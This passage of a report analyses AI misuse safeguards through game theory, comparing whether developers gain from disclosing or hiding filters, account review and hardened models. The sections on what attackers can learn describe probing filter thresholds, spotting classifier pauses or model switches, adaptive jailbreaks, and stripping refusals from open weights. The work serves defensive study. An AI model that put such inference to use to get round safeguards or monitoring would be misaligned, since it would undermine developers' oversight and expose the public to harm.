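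| Fraud | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Malware | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |

If the attacker makes one attempt, the team should spend two-thirds of its time reviewing pathogen advice and a sixth each on fraud and malware, whether or not the attacker can see this split. If the attacker makes two attempts of different kinds and the developer publishes its split, the same split is still best. The attacker then attempts fraud and malware, and the developer loses 5. If the split is secret, the team should divide its time equally between fraud and malware and never review pathogen advice. The attacker then always seeks pathogen advice and one of the other two, and the developer loses 12.5.

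A secret review can't deter anyone, so its only value is the harm it prevents. Reviewing pathogen advice prevents a harm of 1. At least one of the other two kinds has at least a 50% chance of facing an attempt, so reviewing it prevents an expected harm of at least 1.5.

With one secret attempt, the attacker seeks pathogen advice 60% of the time and each of the other two targets 20% of the time, which makes all three equally worth reviewing. The attacker can't keep that balance with two attempts, because doubling these probabilities would put pathogen advice at 120%. Korzhyk and colleagues show that if no doubled probability exceeds 100%, the defender's Nash strategy for one attack also works for two.

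### Whether AI misuse meets the conditions

A popular AI model has many attackers at once, but that alone doesn't break the equivalence. In the paper's model, a second strike on the same target adds nothing. If instead a thousand people with the same payoffs each choose one kind of misuse, and every attempt adds its own harm, the developer is playing the one-attacker game a thousand times over. The same split is then best whether or not the attackers observe it.

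When attackers want different things, the best safeguard can depend on whether they observe it. Take the pathogen and fraud rows of the table, and suppose two attackers make one attempt each. One is a fraudster with no interest in pathogens, and the other is an opportunist with the gains in the table.

If the split is secret, the team should always review fraud, because the fraudster is certain to try it and a review saves 3. The opportunist expects this and seeks pathogen advice, and the developer loses 11. If the developer publishes the split, the team should spend three-quarters of its time on pathogen advice, which is just enough to make the opportunist switch to fraud. The loss then falls to 2 × 0.75 × 3 = 4.5. Publishing the split therefore changes which split is best, even though neither attacker strikes twice.

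Real attackers probably differ at least this much, and one person can open several accounts. Von Stengel and Zamir also found that most of their conclusions don't hold for leadership games with three or more players.

Security games also leave out the downsides of a safeguard. They assume that the developer already has a team to assign and that covering a target always helps when it is attacked. The strict filter violates the second assumption, because with it the developer loses 9 instead of 8 when someone actually attempts misuse. The equivalence is therefore most believable when a developer is dividing an existing team among similar kinds of misuse, and much less so when it is deciding how strict a filter should be or how much harm to honest users it will accept.

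### A proposal for AI oversight

In February 2026, four researchers at Harvard, including Milind Tambe, who had also worked on the airport games, proposed using Stackelberg security games to allocate limited AI oversight. Their paper, *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, applies the standard model, with one target per attacker, at three stages:

- Training. Malicious contributors corrupt some of the human feedback used to train a model, and an auditor decides which samples or contributors to recheck.
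- Evaluation. An auditing organisation divides human experts and weaker AI models among areas such as coding, medicine and law, and they look for failures there before release.
- Deployment. A company that runs several models decides which to use for each task, given that attackers will look for tasks assigned to the weaker ones.

Only the deployment stage deals directly with users who seek harmful help. Even there, the "attacker" may stand for the worst possible accidental failure, which has no payoffs and can't be deterred.

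The paper is a research agenda with no experiments, and nobody has yet tested the systems it proposes. Its evidence that the approach can work comes from physical security, where, according to the paper, such games have saved the US government more than $100 million. But nobody can list a chatbot's possible misuses the way an airport can list its terminals. The paper names this as an open problem, along with estimating the payoffs and learning how attackers behave from limited jailbreak logs.

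It also concedes that attackers won't see an auditing policy in full, and defends the Stackelberg assumption as a "conservative design principle", because a policy that is robust when some of it leaks is likely to be robust in milder settings too. That is right for zero-sum games, and for security games that meet the condition on schedules and have a single attack, but it can be wrong in other games. Suppose the developer facing the fraudster and the opportunist spent 75% of its review time on pathogen advice to deter the opportunist. If neither attacker knew this, the opportunist would still seek pathogen advice, and the developer would lose 12.5, more than the 11 it would lose with the policy designed for secrecy.

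## What do games built from measured attacks and defences show?

The games so far used illustrative or random payoffs. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured theirs by running attacks on image classifiers, AI models that label what a picture shows. They then calculated how much a defender loses by revealing whether its model is hardened against such attacks. Revealing this made the defender worse off in 11 of 18 games, but never by much more than one percentage point.

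### Attacks prepared on a stand-in

The attacks use adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. The attacker in these experiments can't inspect the defender's model or test pictures on it, so they prepare each picture on a stand-in, a different model for the same task, and hope that pictures that fool the stand-in will also fool the defender's model.

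The defender can use an ordinary model or a hardened one, which is built to resist altered pictures. The attacker prepares an altered picture on a stand-in model, which can also be ordinary or hardened. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a simultaneous-move game because the attacker learns nothing about the target model before delivering the picture. They think a Stackelberg game fits an attacker who can read the model's internals or query it repeatedly.

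They ran nine published attacks on two standard picture collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 181 models. Eighteen of the models were stand-ins and the other 163 were targets. The attacker's payoff is the percentage of pictures that the target mislabels, and the defender wants this to be as low as possible. These are the averages over the nine attacks:

| Target | No attack | Ordinary stand-in | Hardened stand-in |
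|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 6.0 | 77.4 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | 12.3 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 24.2 | 57.4 | 32.4 |
| ImageNet, hardened | 28.3 | 30.0 | 32.6 |

On average, attackers did better when their stand-in model matched the defender's choice of an ordinary or hardened model. Matching gained them 25 to 51 points against an ordinary target, but only 2.5 to 6.5 against a hardened one. The exceptions were two of the weakest attacks, which did better with an ordinary stand-in against hardened ImageNet models. How well a hardened stand-in resisted attack made no consistent difference, so the games use one of middling strength.

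### One game rebuilt

The attack called VNI-FGSM gives this game on ImageNet. The numbers are the attacker's payoffs, and the game is zero-sum.

| | Defender uses ordinary model | Defender uses hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker prepares on ordinary model | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Attacker prepares on hardened model | 34.84 | 36.41 |

Neither side has a choice that is always best. The hardened model is far better for the defender if the attacker prepares on an ordinary stand-in, but slightly worse if the attacker prepares on a hardened one. Let *p* be the probability that the defender uses the ordinary model. The attacker's expected payoff is 58.16*p* + 30.01(1 − *p*) = 30.01 + 28.15*p* from preparing on an ordinary stand-in, and 34.84*p* + 36.41(1 − *p*) = 36.41 − 1.57*p* from preparing on a hardened one. These are equal when 29.72*p* = 6.40, so *p* = 21.53%.

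At that mixture, the attacker gets 36.07 with either stand-in. The same method gives an equilibrium in which the attacker prepares on an ordinary model 5.28% of the time.

If the defender has to pick one model and disclose the choice, the attacker matches the attack to it. The error rate is then 58.16% for the ordinary model and 36.41% for the hardened one, so the defender picks the hardened one. Disclosure therefore raises the error rate from 36.07% to 36.41%.

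On CIFAR-10, the same attack gives a game in which the defender loses nothing by disclosing its choice of model. The hardened model has the lower error rate whichever stand-in the attacker uses, so the defender always chooses it, and the attacker can work that out without being told.

### How large the cost is

There are 18 such games, one for each attack on each collection. In the 11 where disclosure leaves the defender worse off, the loss ranges from 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points and averages 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet.

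Each of these games limits the attacker to one attack method. When Fenaux and colleagues let the attacker choose among all nine methods, the penalty falls to zero on CIFAR-10 and to 0.18 points on ImageNet. This is more realistic because a real attacker can download several methods and use the best. The ImageNet figure is also small compared with sampling error. A different set of 5,000 ImageNet pictures would typically shift an error rate of 36% by about 0.7 points, although comparisons between attacks vary less because they all use the same pictures.

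Much of the measured loss from disclosure comes from mistakes that no attacker caused. A hardened ImageNet model mislabels 28.34% of untouched pictures, against 24.22% for an ordinary one, and the payoffs include these errors. Subtracting them leaves only the errors the attacker adds. In the VNI-FGSM game, the attacker adds 33.94 points against the ordinary model and 1.67 against the hardened one with one stand-in, and 10.62 and 8.07 with the other. The hardened model is then better for the defender in both cases, so the defender has no reason to mix and loses nothing from disclosure. After the same subtraction in all 18 games, the loss exceeds 0.01 points in only three, and the largest is 0.27.

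Total errors are the right measure for a company that cares about every wrong label. Secrecy benefits such a company by sometimes letting it use the more accurate ordinary model without the attacker preparing for it. The added errors seem more relevant to a developer worried about misuse.

These figures may be too low. They compare an attacker who knows the defender's choice with one who has worked out the equilibrium and so already prepares on a hardened model most of the time. Real attackers may not be so careful. Earlier published tests of these attacks used only ordinary stand-ins. An attacker who copied them and used VNI-FGSM would fool a hardened CIFAR-10 model 15.68% of the time. On learning that the model was hardened, the attacker could switch stand-ins and reach 29.47%. The defender would then lose nearly 14 percentage points through disclosure, whereas the equilibrium comparison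 for the same game gives a loss of zero.

### Does transparency harm security?

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security, and that hiding whether a model is hardened is a beneficial strategy. Their results support a narrower claim, because the defender in their Stackelberg game can be open only by committing to a single choice, which rules out randomising. The games are zero-sum, so by the minimax theorem a defender that randomises could publish the probabilities it uses and do no worse. For example, if an ImageNet service announced that it sends a random 21.53% of pictures to an ordinary model and the rest to a hardened one, the attacker would still get 36.07, whichever stand-in model it used.

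Revealing which model will handle each picture is what harms the service. An attacker who knew this would match its attack to the model every time and get 0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 36.41 = 41.09. The service would then do better to use the hardened model for everything, which would limit the attacker to 36.41.

Still, the conclusion partly holds for a company that runs only one model. It has no mixture to publish, and any true statement about whether the model is hardened reveals which option it chose. To publish a mixture, it would have to run both models and choose between them at random for each picture, which would take a lot of extra work to gain a third of a percentage point.

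The study's design also rules out any benefit from disclosure, because the games are zero-sum and the attacker can't choose to stay away. Disclosure was worthwhile in the account-review game because it deterred attackers, which can't happen here.

The study's image classifiers are not misuse safeguards. The most similar safeguard is an input filter, which also sorts what it receives and which an attacker might study through a stand-in. But the study's attacker gets one attempt and no feedback, whereas a user whose request is blocked can usually reword it and try again. A filter also burdens honest users, which an error rate on attacked pictures does not measure. The study gives good evidence that attackers benefit from matching their attack to the defence, but only weak evidence about how much an AI company would lose by describing its filters.

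### Spam filters

Spam is closer to misuse, because senders reword their messages to get past a filter. Researchers at the University of Potsdam and their colleagues built both kinds of game for spam filtering more than a decade earlier. The designer sets how much weight the filter gives each word, and the sender then adds or deletes words, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. The games aren't zero-sum, because the sender wants messages delivered and has no interest in making the filter fail for its own sake.

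*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) proposes a game in which an email sender sees the filter before changing anything. The paper argues that this fits senders who can experiment with a filter. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012), both sides move at once. That paper calls the assumption that the sender fully knows the filter "usually a pessimistic approximation of reality", since email companies don't fully document their security measures.

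Both papers use the same four collections of dated emails, which together contain about 481,000 messages from 1999 to 2010. In the 2011 tests, each filter learned from 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the oldest 4,000 in a collection, then sorted the later mail in date order. Its score combined the share of spam it caught with the share of flagged messages that were spam. Each collection's later mail was split into 20 periods, which gives 80 comparisons between any two filters.

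Brückner and Scheffer tested three Stackelberg filters, each based on a different assumption about what the sender wants. In two of them, the sender wants a low spam score. In the linear version, every reduction in the score is worth the same to the sender, while in the logistic version further reductions are worth almost nothing once a message is safely past the filter. The third is based on the worst-case assumption that the sender wants the filter to be wrong. The table counts the periods in which each filter did significantly better or worse than the simultaneous-move filter.

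| Stackelberg filter | Better | Worse | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 16 | 14 | 50 |
| Linear | 17 | 33 | 30 |
| Worst case | 2 | 57 | 21 |

The logistic row is the fairest test of whether move order matters, because the simultaneous-move filter is also logistic. In that row, the two filters perform almost equally well. A designer who expected pure malice did badly against people who were mostly trying to sell things, and the large differences between rows suggest that the designer's assumption about what the sender wants mattered more than its assumption about what the sender sees.

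Filters built from both kinds of game did better than ordinary logistic regression, a standard method that ignores the sender and relies on future mail resembling past mail. Against it, the simultaneous-move filter won 72 periods and lost none, and the logistic Stackelberg filter won 57 and lost 5. The advantage was slight in the one collection that covered only a few months, probably because senders had little time to change their messages.

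The theory behind the simultaneous-move filter in these tests relied on a 2009 theorem about when the game has exactly one equilibrium. Kanzow found a mistake in the proof, and Brückner and colleagues replaced the theorem. The mistake doesn't affect the measured scores, but it makes it less certain that the 2011 filter was the equilibrium choice. In the 2012 tests, simultaneous-move filters again did better than ordinary ones, but those tests did not include a Stackelberg filter. In his doctoral thesis, *Prediction Games* (2012), Brückner says only that the relative performance of the game-based filters "varies".

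All of these comparisons use recorded mail, whose senders were reacting to the filters they faced at the time, not to the filters under test. The results therefore show which filter coped best with several years of changing spam, but not what would have happened if senders had been able to see that filter.

Brückner and colleagues partly made up for this by simulating a sender who makes the equilibrium changes. On mail from a commercial email provider, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.957 when the sender changed nothing and 0.912 when the sender adapted. The game-based filter scored 0.924 and 0.925, respectively, so it was worth using only if the sender was more than about 72% likely to adapt. On mail from public mailing lists, the game-based filter gave up much less when the sender changed nothing, and the same calculation gives a threshold of about 14%. The performance lost by preparing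 for a strategic attacker can therefore vary widely, even for the same kind of filter.

Later work on the Stackelberg version has concentrated on how to solve it. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) explains that such problems are generally very hard to solve exactly, which has limited their practical use. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) continues the work on methods that need less computation. Faster methods make it practical to train a filter on the assumption that attackers see it, but they can't establish whether real attackers do see it.

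### The missing table for language models

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that estimates a payoff table of this kind for language-model safeguards. The closest was *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025), which models jailbreaking as a game between an attacker searching for successful prompts and a program trying to block promising routes in advance. It reports that successful jailbreaks went from dense clusters to isolated points, which suggests that the defence works but doesn't measure what the developer would lose if attackers knew about it.

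A developer could adapt the image study to measure this by building two versions of a filter and asking testers to prepare jailbreaks on a stand-in for one or the other. Running every set of jailbreaks against both versions would fill in the four cells. To cover the issues that matter for misuse, the developer would also need to count the honest requests that each version refused, let testers retry after a refusal, and record how long they kept trying. The last is probably the hardest to get right, because a paid tester has less reason to give up than an attacker who fears a ban.

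## What can attackers learn about a developer's safeguards?

The image and spam studies had to assume what an attacker knew. For language models, much of what an attacker can know is public, because developers publish long documents about their safeguards and anyone with an account can see how a model responds. Attackers can usually learn which kinds of safeguard a developer runs, and they often see one act on their own requests. They have much more trouble learning the settings, such as how suspicious a request must look before a filter blocks it, or what share of accounts staff review.

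### What developers publish

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than its earlier models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company built the new filters. Staff sorted uses of the model into those that were prohibited, those that were clearly acceptable, and those that might be acceptable but could also help someone make a weapon. They generated artificial examples of all three and trained the filters on them. An attacker can also read that the filters initially covered only biological weapons, and that Anthropic did not design them to block single, commonly available facts. Slower, more accurate monitors check conversations afterwards, but can't intervene immediately.

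Anthropic withheld the details of its threat models, which describe the attackers and the routes to a weapon that worried it most. It said it did so "To avoid inadvertently increasing the likelihood of attempted misuse". That concern is about giving people ideas rather than helping them get past a filter.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives the second kind of reason. When it released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it published a short *Safety overview* (2026), which names the main protections, and a much longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The safeguards part of the system card is a public summary of an internal report. OpenAI withheld some of that report because it contains "information potentially useful to attackers". It also withheld three detailed scenarios, each about a different pathogen and attacker, but showed them to a few trusted outsiders.

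The public summary still reveals a lot about the safeguards. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model assesses what kind of threat the response might pose and blocks it if it is dangerous. OpenAI also says that a suspicious account can face extra monitoring, stricter blocking, loss of some capabilities, suspension or a ban. It does not give the thresholds for these penalties, saying only that the thresholds vary between products and will keep changing.

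An attacker may therefore know that a filter exists without knowing its threshold. In the filter game, a statement that the developer runs a filter wouldn't reveal whether it chose the light or the strict one.

Attackers can learn a little more from test results. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a safeguarded version of Astra. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. An attacker who reads this learns that about one in six of the harmful requests got through, but not which ones.

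That figure works differently from the published probabilities in the earlier games. A developer that reviews a random 20% of accounts can draw a new sample every month, so an attacker who escaped last month is no safer this month. But a filter with a fixed threshold will probably treat a repeated request much the same way, so an attacker who finds a gap can keep using it until the developer closes it.

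Developers also disclose that some users get fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra protections in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Attackers can infer that the underlying model can do more than Fable 5.1 will do for them.

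### Redactions and later changes

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It may redact a report to meet legal duties or to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, and it explains the public safety reason as "not disclosing information that could be exploited to cause harm". It promises to acknowledge each redaction and to try to give a short reason for it. In the contents list of the February 2026 report, for example, Anthropic replaced the title of one appendix with "Appendix redacted", so readers can see that an appendix was withheld but can learn very little else about it.

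Some outsiders see material that the public does not. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed a version of an Anthropic document with five passages that the public version lacks, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The review covered AI systems that speed up AI research, so it does not show how much Anthropic withholds about misuse filters.

Even an accurate description can go out of date. Anthropic's policy is to keep its practices consistent with what a Risk Report describes, or to track noteworthy changes and report them, generally in a later report. It could therefore relax a filter months before telling the public. In its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also said it might remove the new protections if it found that the model did not need them.

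A Stackelberg leader can't go back on its choice, but a developer can change its safeguards after publishing these documents, so they are weaker than the commitments in the earlier games. An attacker who reads one learns what the developer was doing when it wrote the document, and can sometimes use the model to find out whether the developer is still doing it.

### What the rules require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without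 defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full text for five years.

Because developers must follow the framework they publish, publishing it is closer to a commitment. A developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. If the state discovered one lapse in ten, as in the earlier example of fines for dropping account reviews, a single fine would deter only lapses that saved less than $100,000. That is very little for the developers that must follow the rule, which all have revenue above $500 million.

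Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories give full reports to the European AI Office and publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce risk. The summaries can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make safeguards less effective if published.

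New York's RAISE Act imposes similar publication duties and also allows redactions, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology released the second public draft of its guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, in January 2025. The draft recommends that developers disclose how they manage misuse risk, but it is voluntary.

A developer could probably comply with all four rules without telling the public the score at which its filter blocks a request or the share of accounts it reviews. The rules call for descriptions of an approach, and the binding ones allow redactions where detail would endanger the public. They therefore make it harder to hide that a safeguard exists, but let the developer keep most of its settings private. Anthropic's 2025 report had already disclosed roughly this much before SB 53 became law.

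### What users learn by trying

When a model refuses a request, the user immediately sees which response the developer chose. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts this with a proposal to secretly slow down suspicious users or give them poorer answers. It describes this proposal as experimental, so refusals and blocks remain the norm.

Attackers can also learn from delays. In some higher-risk uses of Astra, a classifier that monitors the model's internal activity can pause an answer while another check determines whether it is harmful. The answer then continues or stops. A user who notices the pause could guess that something triggered a check, even if the answer continues. Ordinary network delays would make this sign unreliable, however.

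When Claude Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5. The model underlying Fable 5 is far better than Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing exploits, which are ways of taking advantage of software flaws. So an expert might recognise the switch from the quality of the answer, while a novice might not.

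Account measures are harder to observe, and someone under extra monitoring may never find out. OpenAI also applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher risk, so what an attacker sees on one account may not hold on another. On a test of writing sample exploits, for example, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted security professionals. An attacker without Daybreak Blue access sees only the standard behaviour, which is one reason OpenAI includes stolen trusted accounts in its threat model.

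A secret review rate is especially hard to learn without losing many accounts. Suppose attackers pooled the results of 100 attempts from separate accounts and found that 20 had led to bans. Even if every review of an attempt leads to a ban, the true review rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. That range includes rates above and below the 20% threshold in the account-review game, so the attackers would have lost 20 accounts without learning whether further attempts were worthwhile.

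Attackers who adapt to what they observe have done better than fixed tests suggested. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) reports that a defence held standard attacks on one model to a 1.8% success rate, but adaptive attacks against the same defence reached 65%. Those attackers had their own copy of the model, so they could learn more than they could have through a chat window.

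OpenAI's testing suggests that attackers who see only a model's responses have a much less complete view of its safeguards than OpenAI's own testers had. Those testers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which OpenAI says made jailbreaks easier to find. They found several new ones that helped with developing exploits, and OpenAI then put mitigations in place. Four outside companies could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, which ordinary users can't, but they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The internal testers also had a great deal of computing power for their searches, so the difference in results may not be due to access alone.

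### How long the knowledge lasts

Attackers can learn about gaps in safeguards from each other. Anthropic works with companies that monitor public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, which suggests that people share and sell them there. Once someone posts a working jailbreak, many others can learn about the gap it exploits without risking their own accounts.

The developer can read the same forums. Anthropic aims to reinforce its classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak within days to weeks, depending on how serious it is. Anthropic also learns from attackers it catches. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says the company used what it learned in each case to strengthen its safeguards. Other attackers presumably also learn something from the published case studies about what gets people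 caught.

A new model can make what attackers learned about earlier models obsolete. OpenAI tested Astra, without its filters, on a fixed set of prompts that attacking programs had written to defeat earlier GPT models. On high-risk biology requests, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. This gap exaggerates Astra's general advantage because the prompts were built to beat its predecessors, but it is a fair comparison for an attacker who hopes to reuse old jailbreaks.

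This matters more for some kinds of misuse than for others. Anthropic's advisers thought that most of the help an AI model could give with a biological weapon would involve repeated conversations over a long period. The developer may repair a gap in its safeguards before an attacker has got all of that help, but a fraudster who wants one convincing message can use the gap as soon as they hear about it.

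### Models that anyone can download

Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model on their own computer. An attacker can then fully examine every safeguard inside the weights, test it as often as they like, and alter it. Muhamed and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows which defence the developer used.

When users run the model themselves, they have no accounts for the developer to review or ban, and the developer receives no record of what they ask. A separate filter works only if the person running the model chooses to install it. The developer may offer a well-guarded version on its own website, but attackers don't need to use it.

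Open weights fit the assumptions of a Stackelberg game better than any other case. The developer moves first, the attacker can see exactly what it did, and the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded. The developer also can't benefit from a hidden random choice, because any random draw would take place on a computer the attacker controls.

But the attacker can also remove some safeguards, and this changes the answer to the filter game. In that game, the developer lost 3 by choosing the strict filter, which deterred the attacker. Suppose the strict option is instead refusal training in a downloadable model, and the attacker can remove it so easily that an attempt is still worthwhile. The developer then loses 3 from the training and 8 from the harm, or 11 in total. It loses only 8 with the light option, which is now better even though the attacker sees everything.

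It therefore matters how easily attackers can remove a safeguard. Anthropic notes that fine-tuning, a short round of further training, probably removes safeguards easily. It thinks passing its own tests of resistance to misuse might be "difficult or impossible" for a model with released weights. According to Muhamed and colleagues, people have already posted thousands of models online with their refusals removed. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data could be harder to undo, because the attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that a model may still develop dangerous abilities by combining harmless material.

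### Leaks and insiders

A developer usually shares with its staff what it withholds from the public. When Anthropic (2025) published a pilot risk report, it made all the redacted text available to METR and to its own technical employees. Its current policy is to share unredacted reports with a large number of employees, who can object if the public version leaves out too much. This is a useful check on the company, but each additional reader could also leak the redacted text.

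Contractors can learn about safeguards from the models themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) concerns access on a very large scale. A contractor with this access could learn what the model does with the filters off, and so what they block, without seeing a document about thresholds.

Anthropic's 2025 security measures focus on preventing theft of model weights. Employees need a second person's approval to access the weights, and limits on outgoing data make it slow to copy such large files. Anthropic designed the measures to stop "basic" insiders and excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state from their scope. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model elsewhere without any monitoring, as they could with an open model.

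Limits on outgoing data don't protect a filter's threshold or a review rate, because either would fit in a text message. A developer that learns one of these settings has leaked can change it, whereas it can't recall stolen weights. The worst case is a leak the developer never discovers, in which case the attacker knows the policy while the developer plans as though it were secret. It is hard to say how often this happens, because an attacker with inside information has good reason to hide it.

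### Which game fits which safeguard

Developers announce that they use a filter, so the sequential game fits that decision. Attackers don't know the filter's threshold at first, so the simultaneous game fits the choice of threshold, but it fits less well as they see more responses. It seems safer for a developer to assume that a persistent attacker will eventually learn roughly what gets through.

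Account review is closer to the simultaneous game. OpenAI gives no review rate in its description of its enforcement, and users can't tell in advance whether anyone will look at their history. In the best version of the account-review game, the developer also hides which accounts it reviews but publishes the rate, so OpenAI may be missing some of the deterrence it could get from the same amount of reviewing.

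The order of moves can reverse when the developer repairs its safeguards. The attacker uses a jailbreak first, and the developer responds after discovering it.

In the table, D marks what developers or researchers have documented, and I marks what is inferred from it. The choice of game is inferred in every row.

| Safeguard | Is the policy visible? | Is the realised choice visible? | How quickly can the developer change it? | Game that fits (I) |
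|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, hosted model | In outline (D) | Yes, when the model refuses (D) | Stricter setting for one account: probably at once; retraining: probably weeks or more (I) | Sequential, with a visible choice |
| Input and output filters | Existence and subject, but not the threshold (D) | Blocks are visible (I); the stage that blocked is not (D) | Days to weeks (D) | Sequential for existence; simultaneous for the threshold until attackers have tested it |
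| Account review and bans | Possible penalties, but not the triggers (D) | Bans, but only afterwards; monitoring mostly not (I) | Probably within days (I) | Simultaneous; sequential with a mixed strategy if the developer publishes a credible rate |
| Vetted access | Existence and broad conditions (D) | Yes, to the applicant (I) | Can restore filters for a user who breaks the terms (D), probably at once (I) | Sequential, with a visible choice |
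| Repair of flaws | General aims (D) | Yes, if the attacker tries the old jailbreak again (I) | Days to weeks (D) | Sequential, often with the attacker moving first |
| Refusal training, open weights | Yes, from the weights (D) | Yes, in full (D) | Never, for copies already downloaded (I) | Sequential, with full observation and an attacker who can also remove the safeguard |

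## What happens when the attacker's view is noisy, partial or costly?

Attackers usually can't see exactly how a safeguard works. A refusal may come from a strict filter or from a lenient one that blocked the request by mistake, and finding out which takes time and sometimes additional accounts. In the sequential games discussed so far, attackers see the developer's policy or its realised choice perfectly and at no cost. In theory, even a tiny departure from that assumption can eliminate the developer's benefit from moving first.

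### A test that is right 99% of the time

Bagwell found that even slight noise in what the follower observes eliminates the leader's advantage. To see why in the filter game, suppose the developer installs one of the two filters and cannot change it. The attacker runs a quick test that identifies the filter correctly 99% of the time. The developer has published no probabilities, so the test is the attacker's only information about which filter is installed.

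There is no equilibrium in which the developer always uses the strict filter and the attacker stays away. An attacker who was sure the filter was strict would dismiss a "light" result as one of the test's rare errors and still stay away. The developer could then switch to the light filter and save 3 without attracting any attempts.

An attacker who is sure the developer chose the light filter makes an attempt and dismisses any "strict" test result as an error. The developer would then lose 9 with the strict filter and 8 with the light one, so it keeps the light one. This is the only equilibrium in which neither side randomizes. The developer's loss of 8 is the same as if the attacker saw nothing, whereas with a perfect test it was 3.

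The argument relies on the assumption that the attacker has worked out the developer's choice before running the test. The attacker therefore learns nothing from the result, however accurate it is.

### The equilibrium that survives

Van Damme and Hurkens showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. The game Bagwell analysed always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small.

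To find it in the filter game, let *s* be the probability that the developer installs the strict filter. Suppose the attacker stays away after a "strict" result and makes an attempt with probability *a* after a "light" one. The probability that the filter is light and the test result is "light" is 0.99(1 − *s*). The probability that the filter is strict but the result is still "light" is 0.01*s*. An attempt gains the attacker 1 against the light filter and loses 1 against the strict one, so after a "light" result the attacker is indifferent between making an attempt and staying away when these two probabilities are equal, which gives *s* = 0.99. A "strict" result is then almost certainly correct, so the attacker does stay away after seeing one.

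The developer must also be indifferent between the two filters. With the light filter, its expected loss is 8 × 0.99*a* = 7.92*a*. With the strict filter, it loses 3 for certain and another 6 if there is an attempt, so its expected loss is 3 + 6 × 0.01*a* = 3 + 0.06*a*. The two are equal when *a* = 3/7.86, or about 38%, and the expected loss is then about 3.02.

The developer has to use the light filter 1% of the time because, if it never did, every "light" result would be an error and the attacker would ignore the test. The attacker's occasional attempts after a "light" result stop the developer from using the light filter more often.

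In a third equilibrium, the developer uses the strict filter only 1% of the time. The attacker always attacks after a "light" result and attacks with probability *b* after a "strict" one. The developer loses 7.92 + 0.08*b* with the light filter and 3.06 + 5.94*b* with the strict one. Setting these equal gives *b* ≈ 83% and a loss of about 7.99.

| Developer uses strict filter | Attempts after "light" | Attempts after "strict" | Developer's loss |
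|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 100% | 8 |
| 1% of the time | 100% | 83% | 7.99 |
| 99% of the time | 38% | 0% | 3.02 |

The good equilibrium exists even when the test is fairly poor. If the test is right 90% of the time, the loss is 3.27. Below about 64%, the good equilibrium no longer exists and the loss is 8. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculated that the equivalent threshold for Bagwell's own example is 75%.

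*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the more hopeful result to games with several leaders and followers. For all but exceptional payoffs, at least one outcome of the noise-free game approximately survives a little noise. The result can still fail, for example when a leader must first buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price, as *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) shows. A developer that relied on a single outside company for identity checks might be in a similar position.

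### Counting on deterrence

With the same payoffs and the same test, the developer can lose about 3 or about 8, depending on what attackers expect, and it can't tell which from its own payoffs. If attackers believe that developers generally skimp on filters, they will attribute signs of a strict filter to chance, and a developer that chooses the strict filter will lose 9.

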